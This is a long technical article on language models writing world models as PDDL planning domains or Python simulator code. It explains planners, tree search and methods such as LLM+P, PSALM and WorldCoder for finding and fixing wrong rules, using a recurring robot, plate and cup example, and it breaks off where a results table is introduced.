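# World models that language models write as planning domains or program code

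## What a written world model is and how an agent plans with one

A written world model is a planning domain or program that a language model writes to describe how an environment responds to actions. The environment can be a board game, a fleet of delivery trucks or a kitchen with a robot in it. An AI agent (software that chooses actions to complete a task) can use a search algorithm to try out sequences of actions in the world model, then carry out one that leads to the goal.

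Planning from an explicit model is much older than language models. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, the planning system used by the robot Shakey. For decades afterwards, specialists wrote most planning models by hand, which takes time and expertise. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have used language models to write them.

### States, actions and plans

A state is the model's description of the environment at one moment. An action is something the agent can do, and a transition is one step of experience, consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. A goal is a condition the agent has to make true. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, and a planner is the search algorithm that looks for a plan.

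The simplest setting in the field is the classical planning problem. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, write it as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩: a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain consists of predicates and actions. A predicate is a named fact that can be true or false of objects, such as "the robot is holding the cup", and a state amounts to a list of the facts that are true. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects: the facts that the action makes true (add) and the facts that it makes false (del). If the precondition of action *a* holds in state *s*, the next state is

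f(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where *s* stands for the set of true facts. A sequence of actions is a plan if the precondition of the first holds in the initial state, the precondition of each later one holds in the state its predecessors produce, and the goal holds at the end. Nothing in this setting is random and nothing is hidden. Both are strong assumptions, and planning researchers have extensions that relax them.

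The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced in 1998. It splits a problem into two files. The domain file defines the object types, predicates and actions shared by every task in the environment. The problem file gives the objects, initial state and goal of a single task. A language model may write either file or both.

### A robot, a plate and a cup

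Here is a small example, constructed for illustration. A one-armed robot stands at a table. On the table is a plate, and on the plate stands a cup. The robot's task is to hold the plate. A correct "pick up" action looks like this in PDDL:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x - item)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty)
                     (not (exists (?y - item) (on ?y ?x))))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
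               (not (hand-empty))
               (forall (?z - item) (not (on ?x ?z)))))
```

The line with "exists" carries the physical common sense: the robot may pick up an object only if nothing stands on it. (Simpler dialects of PDDL lack "exists" and "forall". There the author adds a predicate such as "clear" and has to update it in every action.) The last effect detaches the object from whatever it stood on. A second action, put-down, requires the robot to be holding the object. It empties the hand and leaves the object on the table, which this model represents by the absence of any "on" fact. The problem file needs three lines:

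```
(:objects cup plate - item)
(:init (hand-empty) (on cup plate))
(:goal (holding plate))
```

A planner can now work forward from the initial state, listing at each point the actions whose preconditions hold.

| Facts that are true | Actions the model allows | Next action in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| hand-empty, on(cup, plate) | pick-up(cup) | pick-up(cup) |
| holding(cup) | put-down(cup) | put-down(cup) |
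| hand-empty | pick-up(cup), pick-up(plate) | pick-up(plate) |
| holding(plate) | put-down(plate) | none: the goal holds |

The plan has three steps, the fewest possible. Two objects and three predicates give seven possible facts, including absurd ones such as the cup standing on itself. Each fact can be true or false, so there are 128 conceivable states, but the two actions can reach only the four in the table. A realistic domain has far more reachable states than anyone could list, though the domain file may still fit on a few pages.

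The same action as a Python function:

```python
def pick_up(state, item):
    hand_empty = state["holding"] is None
    nothing_on_top = item not in state["on"].values()
    if not (hand_empty and nothing_on_top):
        raise ValueError("precondition of pick_up does not hold")
    still_on = {top: base for top, base in state["on"].items()
                if top != item}
    return {"holding": item, "on": still_on}
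```

The initial state is then `{"holding": None, "on": {"cup": "plate"}}`. The two versions describe the same behaviour but suit different kinds of search. A classical planner can inspect a PDDL precondition and work out which facts it still has to make true, but it can usually only run a Python function and look at the result. However, Python can express nearly anything, including arithmetic, loops and scoring rules that would be very awkward to write in PDDL.

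### The model as a complete program

A code world model is a written world model in the form of a program that computes the next state, and often the legal actions and rewards too. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, sets out a typical interface of five functions:

| Function | What it returns | In the plate-and-cup example |
|---|---|---|
| `initial_state()` | the starting state | hand empty, cup on plate |
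| `legal_actions(state)` | the actions open to the agent | at the start, only picking up the cup |
| `apply_action(state, action)` | the next state | after that action, the robot holds the cup |
| `is_terminal(state)` | whether the episode is over | true once the robot holds the plate |
| `returns(state)` | the final score of each player | 1 for the robot |

In this form, the precondition test moves into `legal_actions`, the remaining lines of `pick_up` become one branch of `apply_action`, and the end test and the score replace the goal.

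The interface in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) adds a function that returns whose turn it is and another that returns what each player can see. In games with hidden cards, the agent does not know the true state, so it cannot start a search from it. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, therefore have the language model write an additional function that takes a player's observations and returns a hidden history of play that could have produced them.

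Several systems search such a program with Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom and, in a separate paper, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed in 2006 for computer Go. The algorithm builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions, and in its basic form it needs no knowledge beyond the rules (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2021). In each round, the search moves down the tree from the current state, adds a new state at the bottom, estimates that state's value (classically by playing random moves to the end of the game), and uses the result to update every state on the path. The usual rule for choosing actions on the way down, UCT, balances moves that have done well against moves the search has hardly tried. It picks the action with the largest value of W(s,a)/N(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s)/N(s,a)). In the notation of *Beyond Games* (2023),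 W(s,a) is the number of wins so far after action *a* in state *s*, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has chosen that action, and N(s) is the number of visits to the state. A larger constant *c* means more exploration. The search can stop at any moment and return the action with the best average result. Lehrach's team runs 1,000 rounds before every move, and in each round the written program computes the legal moves and their consequences.

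### Soundness relative to the model

Most classical planners are sound, meaning that any plan they return is correct, and complete, meaning that they find a plan if one exists. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give this as their main reason for using them in *LLM+P*. These mathematical guarantees apply only to the model, so a plan that works in the model may still fail in the environment it describes.

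Suppose someone has glued the plate to the table. The model has no predicate for glue, so the three-step plan remains valid, but the robot can't lift the plate. Or suppose the domain is right but the robot's camera misses the cup. The initial state then lacks the fact on(cup, plate), so a sound planner returns a one-step plan to pick up the plate, and when the robot does this, the cup goes with the plate or falls.

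Completeness has the same limit. If the goal becomes holding the plate with the cup still on it, a complete planner will correctly report that no plan exists, because no sequence of the two actions in the model leads there. In the real world, waiters routinely carry plates this way.

Monte Carlo tree search offers a weaker assurance, which also depends on the model being correct. Lehrach and colleagues expect play to get closer to optimal as the agent uses more computation, provided that everything the language model wrote is correct. Aguilar Martín's planner never uses the true game during its search, so the search cannot reveal a wrong rule, and more search only improves the agent's play in the game that the program describes.

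The guarantee is still useful because, if a plan fails, one can rule out a mistake in the search and check the domain, the initial state or the robot's execution. But it makes whoever approves the model responsible for its correctness, and Guan and colleagues warn that people may accidentally certify a wrong domain.

### Similar names, different things

Much of the literature uses "world model" for a language model that predicts the next state itself. WebDreamer, for example, prompts GPT-4o to describe the page that a click would bring up. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes such systems from those in which the language model writes code, and running the code produces the next state. Code gives the same answer every time, and someone can inspect it before the agent acts. These are advantages even where language models predict well. According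 to the survey, language models trained as predictors reach about 99% accuracy on single steps in some structured text environments. Code suits a narrower range of environments, however. The survey recommends it where the rules are fixed and someone can write them down, as with games and software tools, and recommends language-model prediction for everyday common sense and the less predictable parts of the web.

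The name of Meta's CWM, short for "Code World Model", is confusing. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes a language model with 32 billion parameters and openly available weights. Meta trained it partly on execution traces, which record how the variables in a Python program change as each line runs, and partly on about three million recorded sessions of a software agent working in isolated computing environments. Given a program, CWM can predict what the variables will contain after the next line. It models code, whereas a code world model of the kind Lehrach and colleagues build is itself a program that models a game. The survey therefore groups CWM with the language models that predict states themselves.

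A language model that writes a world model differs from one that writes the plan directly or acts as the policy (the rule that picks an action in each state). In *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) call the second kind "LLMs-as-Planners" and use "LLMs-as-Modelers" for models that produce a description for a separate planner to use. A language model acting as planner might output "pick up the cup, put it down, pick up the plate". This plan is right, but it does not contain the rule that made the first two steps necessary.

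Liu and colleagues compared the two arrangements in 2023, giving GPT-4 twenty tasks in each of seven robot planning domains. GPT-4 either wrote the plan itself or, in the method they called LLM+P, translated the task into PDDL for the planner Fast Downward, which searched for up to 200 seconds. With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 alone found a correct plan for 30% of the tasks in Blocksworld, a domain about restacking blocks, and the shortest plan for 15%. LLM+P found the shortest plan for 90%. In Storage, where hoists move crates, GPT-4 alone found the shortest plan for none of the tasks and LLM+P for 85%. Neither arrangement solved any task in Floortile, where robots paint patterns on floor tiles. Without the worked example, LLM+P scored zero in all seven domains. One problem file that GPT-4 wrote without the example used a predicate that did not exist and omitted the fact that the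 bottom block stood on the table.

The low scores for GPT-4 alone are now out of date. Liu and colleagues asked how far language models could plan directly and answered "not at all", but two years later *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reported that a better prompting method let language models beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks without outside help. The argument for written models therefore has to be that they put the agent's assumptions about the world in a form that a planner can search and a person can check, rather than that language models plan badly.

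LLM+P only partly achieves that, because Liu and colleagues assumed that a human expert supplies the domain file and had GPT-4 write only the problem file. In the plate-and-cup example, GPT-4 would have written the three lines with the objects, the initial state and the goal, and a person would have written the line with "exists". Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the domain as well, and WorldCoder, an agent from 2024, writes a simulator program while it acts. When the language model also writes the rules, the planner's guarantee depends on those rules being correct.

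How often does a language model get these rules wrong, for instance by leaving out a line like the one with "exists", and would anyone notice before the cup fell? It is also unclear how closely a given agent follows the model it has written. A robot that takes every step from the planner has to follow that model, but Guan and colleagues also tried having a language model propose the plan and using the written model only to check it. Both uncertainties affect what an overseer, meaning a person or a tool working for a person that checks what an agent will do and why, can learn from a page of PDDL or a thousand lines of Python.

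## Writing a planning domain from a description in words

In May 2023 Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo write planning domains from short English descriptions, and experts marked the mistakes. Both language models are long out of date, so the error counts are only of historical interest. But researchers were still using the main steps of the pipeline in 2026, and most of the changes concern who or what finds the wrong rules, which was originally the experts' job.

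### The prompt and the predicate list

The user starts with a list of actions that the robot can already carry out, such as wiping a surface, and a sentence or two about each. A program then prompts the language model once per action. The prompt contains:

- instructions for writing preconditions and effects in PDDL
- two worked examples from Blocksworld: putting a block on the table and picking one up from it
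- a description of the domain, including the robot's physical limits (the household robot has one gripper, so it can't open the fridge while holding a mug)
- a description of the action, with any conditions the user already knows about
- a list of the predicates that the model has defined so far

The list of predicates starts empty. For each action, the model returns the parameters, preconditions, effects and any new predicates, with an English definition of each new predicate. The program adds the new predicates to the list before moving to the next action, which keeps the vocabulary consistent. If one action made "on" true and another required "resting-on", a planner would treat them as unrelated facts and might never find a plan that needs both actions.

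Because the program goes through the actions in order, the model may describe how to pick something up from a piece of furniture before it reaches the action for opening furniture, and so not consider that furniture can be closed. The program therefore goes through all the actions a second time with the full list of predicates. Guan and colleagues preferred short prompts to asking for the whole domain at once, partly because short prompts left room in the model's context window for a conversation about mistakes. Asking for the whole domain might have given the model a better overall view.

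### Finding and correcting mistakes

Simple scripts check the form of each action. They look for keywords outside the basic dialect of PDDL, object types that do not exist, and predicates whose names clash with a type or another predicate. When a script finds a problem, it sends a description to the model, which then revises the action. The scripts would have sent back the pick-up action in the plate-and-cup example because it uses "forall". GPT-4's most common error was to list an existing predicate as new.

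VAL checks for other errors of form. Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox described this validation program in the early 2000s, and the International Planning Competition used it. It does two jobs that recur throughout this field. Given a domain file, it reports errors such as a household object where a predicate expects a piece of furniture. Given a domain and a plan, it works through the plan and reports any action whose precondition does not hold and any goal left unmet. VAL can only compare one piece of formal text with another, so it will accept a well-formed rule that is wrong about how a kitchen works.

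In this pipeline, a person has to find such rules. Since most users can't read PDDL, the language model translates each action into English, using the definitions it wrote for the predicates. The user objects in English, and the program adds the objection to the conversation in which the model wrote the action. In Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane, GPT-4 allowed a plane to fly between any two locations in different cities. The expert explained that planes can only land at airports, but didn't say which lines to change. GPT-4 then created a predicate "airport" and required it of both the origin and the destination.

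Guan and colleagues did not expect users to catch every mistake by reading, so they suggested looking for more after planning. If the planner finds no plan, the user proposes one, and the validator identifies the first step that the domain doesn't allow. For example, GPT-4's action for slicing food required the food to be on a cutting board and directly on the furniture at the same time, so any sensible plan would fail at that step. If the planner finds a plan but it fails in the real environment, an action at or before the failure probably lacks a precondition or an effect.

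### What GPT-4 got wrong

Graduate students who knew PDDL annotated and corrected the domains. The error counts below come from their annotations. A literal is a predicate or its negation, and a plus sign means the output was too messy for an exact count.

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and literals | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5-Turbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | 218+ |
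| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld (changing a wheel) | 13 | 108 | 4 | 94+ |

Across the 41 actions, GPT-4 made 59 errors and GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350. Of GPT-4's errors, 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects, and only three were syntax errors. The syntax count leaves out errors that the simple scripts had already caught, so it understates how often GPT-4 broke the rules of PDDL.

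GPT-4 made about one error for every five parameters and literals in Household, but one for every 27 in the other two domains, Logistics and Tyreworld. Those two come from planning competitions, so GPT-4 may have seen versions of them in training. Tantakoun and colleagues note that a later benchmark study found high rates of this kind of contamination in the test domains from this experiment. Household has more unusual physical constraints and is probably the better guide to how GPT-4 would have handled a new environment.

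One of the Household mistakes is in the action for picking up an object from a piece of furniture. The user had told GPT-4 that the object must not be stacked on top of something else. GPT-4 included this condition but left out the converse, that nothing may be stacked on the object, which is the rule the "exists" line expresses in the plate-and-cup example. It left this out even though one of the worked examples in the prompt was the Blocksworld action for picking up a block, whose first precondition is that the block is clear. GPT-4 had also defined a predicate "object-clear" for objects with nothing on top of them, while writing the action for stacking. The experts marked the same omission in at least four other actions, including opening a lunch box. Guan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had a shallow understanding of how actions affect one another, especially where spatial reasoning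 is involved.

GPT-4 was much better at correcting errors than at avoiding them. Of its 59 errors, 56 were factual. Fixing those took 59 messages from the expert: one for each error, one repeat, and two about new errors that GPT-4 introduced during the corrections. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to fix all of the same errors and sometimes added others.

### Planning with the corrected domains

The team then set 27 tasks in Household and 21 in Logistics. They supplied the initial states, and GPT-4 translated the user's instructions into goals. They compared three ways of producing a plan:

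| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the plan alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes the plan and VAL checks it against the corrected domain | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward searches the corrected domain | 95% | 100% |

Fast Downward failed only where GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. In the middle row, GPT-4 received up to eight rounds of feedback per task but often repeated the same plan or made new mistakes while fixing old ones.

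The 95% and 100% measure how well a planner does with a domain that a language model drafted and experts then corrected. They don't show that GPT-4 could write a usable domain on its own. A later experiment gives some idea of what happens without the corrections. In *Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback*, Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write the preconditions and effects for seven planning domains in a single attempt. It recovered between 41% and 70% of them, depending on the domain. With those domains, a planner solved none of the twenty tasks in six of the seven and 5% in the other. A plan works only if all the rules it relies on are right, so a domain that is two-thirds correct may be useless. However, the domains and prompts were different from those of 2023, so these figures don't directly show how the 2023 domains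 would have done without corrections.

GPT-4's own plans had the advantage of following the order given in an instruction, such as bringing a fork before a plate, although the domain had no predicates to express it. Fast Downward's plans occasionally included steps that were physically possible but odd, such as putting a knife down on a toaster. A domain can omit the user's preferences even after an expert has corrected all its rules.

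### Checking a domain against itself

Most work since then has tried to reduce the need for an expert. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) describes formal, symbolic and interaction-based feedback as increasingly central to the field. These kinds of feedback can reveal different mistakes, and the missing "exists" line is a good test case for comparing them.

The easiest approach is to look for inconsistencies within the domain. Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, start with a brief goal such as "prepare a pizza". GPT-4 expands it into a description of the initial state, the goal, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. It then writes the domain and the problem together as JSON, a common data format, and a program converts the result to PDDL. They use JSON because GPT-4's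 training data contained far more of it than PDDL. Automatic checks look for mistakes such as undeclared parameters, wrong types and undefined predicates. Each error message includes a suggested fix, and GPT-4 has up to 15 rounds to remove the errors.

More than three-quarters of the errors were wrong types or wrong or undeclared parameters. Tyreworld began with 119 errors on average. This figure can't be compared with the four errors in the earlier study, because the automatic checks count different things and GPT-4 had much less information to start from.

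When the checks find nothing more, Fast Downward looks for a plan. If there is none, a further analysis looks for actions that can never take place and for predicates that are missing from the initial state and that no action changes. Smirnov and colleagues used the results of this analysis to improve the pipeline by hand and did not feed them back to GPT-4. In five runs per domain, the goal was reachable every time for the three simpler domains, four times for Household and once for Tyreworld.

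A reachability check is good at exposing rules that are too strict, because these can block every route to the goal. A missing precondition makes the goal easier to reach. Without the "exists" line, the planner would find a plan sooner, and the check would still show that the goal is reachable.

One of the consistency checks flags any fact in the initial state that does not appear in a precondition. It would flag "on" here, because without the "exists" line no precondition mentions it. But the error message suggests several fixes, and the first is to delete the fact. If GPT-4 did that, the domain would pass, with the same result as when the robot's camera misses the cup. In a larger domain, another action would probably mention "on", and the check would not flag it. Smirnov and colleagues leave semantic correctness to a person. They report that correcting a generated domain by hand took minutes,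 while writing one from scratch would take hours.

Other researchers have used language models as the critics, and Tantakoun and colleagues describe two such systems. NL2Plan, by Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, splits the writing into several steps and adds automated feedback based on common sense. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn have several language models write alternative versions of each action, and a text encoder then measures how closely each version matches the English description. Both methods can detect errors that a consistency check misses, such as an action that doesn't match its description. Neither interacts with the environment, so if the description doesn't mention that a cup may be standing on the plate, and the models don't add it, the omission goes undetected.

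### Learning from failed actions

An agent can correct a planning domain by trying actions in the environment and seeing which ones fail. Zhu and colleagues use this approach in a method called PSALM. The agent starts with the object types, the predicates, the names and parameters of the actions, and one task. It has to work out the preconditions and effects of every action.

In each round, the planner searches for a plan using the agent's current guesses about the rules. If it finds one, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the language model continues one of the planner's longest partial plans. Before the agent acts, a program checks the first ten steps against the current guesses and replaces any action that they rule out. The agent then acts until it reaches the goal or an action fails. It records what each successful action changed and, if an action failed, an error message that names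 a precondition the action did not meet. The language model and a simple rule-based program both infer preconditions and effects from this record. The environment then returns to its initial state, and the next round begins.

Each inferred condition carries a degree of belief *p*, which starts at 1. After every later round the method updates it:

p_new = γ·p_old + (1 − γ)·m

Here *m* is 1 if the new round produced the same condition again and 0 otherwise. For conditions that only the language model has proposed, γ is 0.8, so the belief in a wrong guess that never recurs falls to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. For conditions that the rule-based program has extracted from the feedback, γ is 1, so the belief never falls. When the planner needs a domain, the method includes each condition with probability *p*.

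With GPT-4-Turbo, the method recovered all the correct conditions in all seven domains, and the planner then solved all the tasks. The accuracy score is the share of the correct conditions that the agent has found, so it does not penalise extra ones. The planning results are some evidence that no extra condition was badly wrong, because such a condition would tend to block plans or make them fail.

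The method relies heavily on the error messages. In these experiments the environment was VAL running the correct domain, so each message effectively revealed a line of that domain. Without the messages, the method still succeeded in Grippers, a very simple domain, but took seven times as many steps. In Termes, a construction domain, it failed to recover the rules. The language model mainly saved time. When the team replaced it with random choices for proposing actions, or left it out when inferring rules, accuracy stayed at 100% but the agent generally needed more steps.

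When a robot in a kitchen fails at an action, it may break a cup, but it gets no error message such as "precondition not met: nothing on the plate". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such messages may be hard to obtain outside a simulator and suggest that human operators could describe the failure. That would again require a person, though only to report what happened. Resetting the environment after each failure is also much easier in a simulator than in a kitchen.

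PSALM can detect the missing "exists" line if the agent tries to lift the plate while the cup is on it. The agent doesn't learn rules it never tests. In Storage, it learned 78.9% of the conditions from the first task alone and had 81.6% after the second. It learned the rest only with the third task, which requires every action. Zhu and colleagues see it as an advantage that the agent can succeed before it has learned the whole domain. But anyone relying on the domain for a new task has reason to be cautious, since success on the first task is little evidence about the remaining fifth of the rules. The agent also can't learn a rule for which it has no predicate, such as one about a plate glued to the table, however often it fails.

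### Plans that should work and plans that should fail

A program can test a domain against a few plans already known to be correct, without taking any actions. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) does this with five tasks in each of eight domains and up to two correct plans per task. The language model writes the domain action by action, much as in 2023. VAL then tries the known plans in that domain. If a plan fails, VAL reports which action could not be carried out or that the plan did not reach the goal.

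There are usually several messages, and repairing one fault may cause another. One variant of the method repeatedly picks a message at random and passes it to the language model. Another builds a tree in which each node is a version of the domain and each branch is the language model's response to a different message. This variant chooses which version to develop next based on how many known plans still fail and how deep the version is in the tree. It stops when all the plans work or after 15 steps.

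Testing a domain with known plans reveals rules that are too strict, but not the missing "exists" line, because the correct three-step plan also works without it. The faulty domain wrongly permits a shorter plan, which nobody has tested.

The second kind of feedback that Oswald and colleagues tried can expose this. It uses landmarks, which here are sets of actions. Every correct plan must include at least one action from each set. In the example, every correct plan includes picking up the cup. A program generates plans from the new domain and checks them for the landmarks. A plan that picks up the plate without picking up the cup lacks a landmark, and this can trigger a message.

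To score the results, the team compared plans in both directions. P is a set of plans from the correct domain and P′ a set from the generated one:

score = ½ · (share of P that works in the generated domain + share of P′ that works in the correct domain)

If each set held only the shortest plan, the plate-and-cup domain without its "exists" line would score ½ · (1 + 0), or 50%, because the three-step plan works in both domains and the one-step plan works only in the faulty one. The study's sets held up to a hundred plans per task.

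With gpt-5-mini, the average score was 54% without feedback. Feedback messages chosen at random raised it to 64% with known plans and 71% with landmarks. The tree search raised these two figures only to 68% and 72%, and it lowered the score in some domains. Combining both kinds of feedback with the search gave a perfect score at least once in every domain, but only 34 of the 160 attempts (20 per domain) were perfect. Someone without the correct domain could not be sure which attempts were perfect.

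The plans and landmarks also came from the correct domain, but in practice a person would have to supply them. Landmarks may be easier to supply than plans, as Oswald and colleagues suggest, since someone who has never seen PDDL can still point out that the cup has to come off first.

Adding plans that ought to fail is another way to catch rules that are too lax. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, worked with twelve competition domains that earlier researchers had damaged by adding and removing preconditions and effects at random. Each domain came with plans that should work and plans that should fail at a particular step. In the plate and cup example, a plan that begins by picking up the plate should fail at step one, and a domain without the "exists" line would not pass that test.

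They compared language models with a symbolic algorithm that looks for the smallest set of changes that makes every test pass. The algorithm always satisfies the tests, but it ignores what the names of actions and predicates mean, and it chooses arbitrarily between equally small sets of changes. Its repairs matched the original domain with an F1 score of 0.49. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of proposed repairs that were right and the share of right repairs that were proposed.) The best language model, GLM 5.2, reached 0.87 from the text of the damaged domain alone, without seeing the tests. Models have improved quickly, as none from 2025 in the comparison scored above 0.53. Yet the domains that GLM 5.2 repaired passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in a domain called Thoughtful. Showing the models the tests raised the best average pass rate to 92%, achieved by DeepSeek V4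 Pro, but left Thoughtful at 6%.

The language models may have succeeded partly because they had memorised the original domains, which are public. They also depend on informative names, and Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out one domain because its names are deliberately misleading. Random damage to an expert's domain is also easier to repair than a language model's own omissions. A model given a "pick up" action without a condition about clear objects may well detect that a line is missing, but GPT-4 left that line out of its own domain even with a correct example in the prompt. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose letting a language model rank the plausible repairs while a symbolic algorithm makes sure that every test passes. They have not yet built such a system, and someone would still have to think of the plan that ought to fail.

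## Learning a simulator program while acting

The method Zhu and colleagues tested relied on error messages that named the violated precondition. In most environments, a failed action changes nothing, and the agent has to work out why. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that learns from such evidence by recording what follows each action and having GPT-4 write a Python program that reproduces the record. Agents built in 2026 still act, check the program against the results and rewrite it in much the same way. Their designers have mostly worked on removing WorldCoder's assumptions.

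### Acting, checking and rewriting

WorldCoder receives each state as a list of objects with their properties, such as a door's position and whether it is open or locked. It also receives a goal in English, such as "open the door". GPT-4 writes a transition function T̂, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It also writes a reward function R̂, which takes the goal as well and returns a reward and whether the episode (one attempt at the task) is over. Because the two functions are separate, a new goal in a familiar environment needs only a new reward function.

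The agent then works as follows:

1. It acts at random until it has recorded ten transitions.
2. GPT-4 sees seven transitions, chosen at random, and writes a first version of the code.
3. A checker runs the code on every recorded transition. If a prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives the counterexamples and revises the code.
4. Once the code meets the two constraints below, a planner searches it and the agent takes the action that the planner recommends. One time in twenty it acts at random instead.
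5. The agent records the result. If the code now violates a constraint, the process returns to step 3.

The agent doesn't call GPT-4 while the program's predictions are correct. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, learning used about 400,000 tokens and cost around $15. After that, the agent could keep playing without further calls to GPT-4.

### Fitting the data and being optimistic

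Let D be the set of recorded transitions. Each one is a tuple (s, a, r, s′, c, d), containing the state, the action, the reward, the next state, the goal, and a value *d* that is 1 if the episode ended there. The first constraint, φ₁, requires the code to fit all of them:

φ₁: for every (s, a, r, s′, c, d) in D, T̂(s, a) = s′ and R̂(c)(s, a, s′) = (r, d)

This is a replay test, and a nearly useless program can pass it when there is little data. In one run that Tang and colleagues describe, the agent's random actions had only turned it in place. GPT-4 wrote a program that fitted this record perfectly but in which turning was the only action that had any effect.

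The second constraint, φ₂, excludes that program. It requires that from the initial state s₀, some sequence of actions should end the episode with a positive reward, according to the code:

φ₂: there are actions a₁, …, aₗ and states s₁, …, sₗ such that T̂(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) = sᵢ for every i, and R̂(c)(sₗ₋₁, aₗ, sₗ) = (r, 1) for some r > 0

If several programs fit the data, the agent should prefer one in which it can succeed. Tang and colleagues call this optimism under uncertainty. An agent that can only turn will never fetch anything, so GPT-4 has to guess what the other actions might do. The planner uses these guesses to find a route to the goal, and the agent tries it.

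The run took place in Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The agent had to pick up a box behind a locked door. GPT-4's guesses and their fate were roughly these:

| What the code assumed | What the agent tried | What the agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Only walls block the way | Walking through the locked door | Locked doors block the way too |
| The agent picks up objects in its own square | Stepping onto the key | It can't enter the key's square |
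| The key leaves the door unlocked but not open | Using the key on the door | The door opens |
| The agent can carry several objects | Picking up the box while holding the key | It has to drop the key first |

Random actions would rarely have taken the agent to the door with the key. The agent got there by planning optimistically, because any plan that failed exposed an error in the program.

Tang and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Under their assumptions, the agent reaches the goal within

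diameter × (K + 1) actions.

The diameter is the length of the shortest route between the two states that are furthest apart. K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which each one is informative, meaning that some candidate program fits all the others but not that one. If the diameter is 20 and K is 5, the limit is 120 actions. Each optimistic plan either succeeds or produces a counterexample within 20 actions, and at most five plans can produce informative counterexamples before one succeeds.

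The theorem assumes an optimal planner, a set of candidate programs that includes the true rules, and a code writer that always finds a program meeting both constraints. It also assumes that the environment has a finite diameter. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so most other states become unreachable and the bound is infinite. The same problem occurs in a kitchen environment where a cup can break and can't be repaired.

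### Rewards that are not there

Until the agent has earned a reward, it has no data about what earns one. To satisfy φ₂, GPT-4 may therefore have to invent a reward that seems achievable. Tang and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open a door with a key it has never found. A program that rewards touching the key would satisfy φ₂. When the agent goes to the key and receives no reward, the new transition contradicts the program. GPT-4 must then remove the invented reward to satisfy φ₁, but the agent is now beside the key it needs to open the door.

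This correction works only if the agent can reach the place where it expects the reward. φ₂ also rules out the conclusion that a task is impossible, so WorldCoder treats a model as faulty even when it correctly finds no plan. Suppose the goal is to hold a plate that someone has glued to the table. After a failed attempt, the code has to predict that lifting the plate does nothing, but φ₂ still requires the code to include some way to hold it. GPT-4 would have to invent one, perhaps by adding a rule that opening a drawer loosens the glue, and the robot would then open the drawer.

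Untested guesses can also survive in the finished program. The final code from the Minigrid run lists lava, alongside walls and keys, among the things that stop the agent moving forward. In Minigrid, the agent can step onto lava, which ends the episode in failure. This task contained no lava, so no transition could have contradicted the rule. The code also still allows the agent to pick up an object in its own square. That guess had not helped the agent get the key, but the agent can never stand on such an object, so the data never ruled it out. The code does not distinguish these rules from the ones the agent tested, and a planner using the program in a level with lava would treat stepping onto it as harmless.

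### Choosing which program to repair

GPT-4's repairs often fail, so WorldCoder accumulates several imperfect programs and has to choose which one to work on next. It scores each by its progress towards the two constraints:

h = (correct predictions + F × optimistic starts) / (recorded transitions + recorded starts)

F is 1 if the program fits every transition and 0 otherwise, so GPT-4 has to fit all the transitions before optimistic starts add to the score. An "optimistic start" is the beginning of an episode from which the program allows a plan that reaches reward. With 95 transitions and five starts, a program that predicts 90 transitions correctly scores 0.90, however many of its starts are optimistic. One that predicts all 95 and is optimistic from three starts scores 0.98.

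Always repairing the program with the highest score could waste many calls on one that GPT-4 is unable to fix. WorldCoder uses an algorithm called REx, which Tang and another group of colleagues developed at the same time. REx treats the choice as a bandit problem, like a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. For each program it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

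and GPT-4 repairs the program with the highest draw. N is the number of failed repairs of that program, and C sets how much the score counts. If C is 20, a new program with a score of 0.9 draws 0.86 on average. After ten failed repairs its average falls to 0.59, level with an untried program that scores only 0.6.

Researchers have used similar rules in repairing ordinary code. *TGPR* (2025) uses one to collect training examples for a debugging model. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) points out that REx uses only scores and counts, and proposes a system that also learns from the content of each suggested edit.

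### What WorldCoder achieved

Tang and colleagues compared WorldCoder with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, and with ReAct, in which a language model reasons about each action before choosing it. The table below includes PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.
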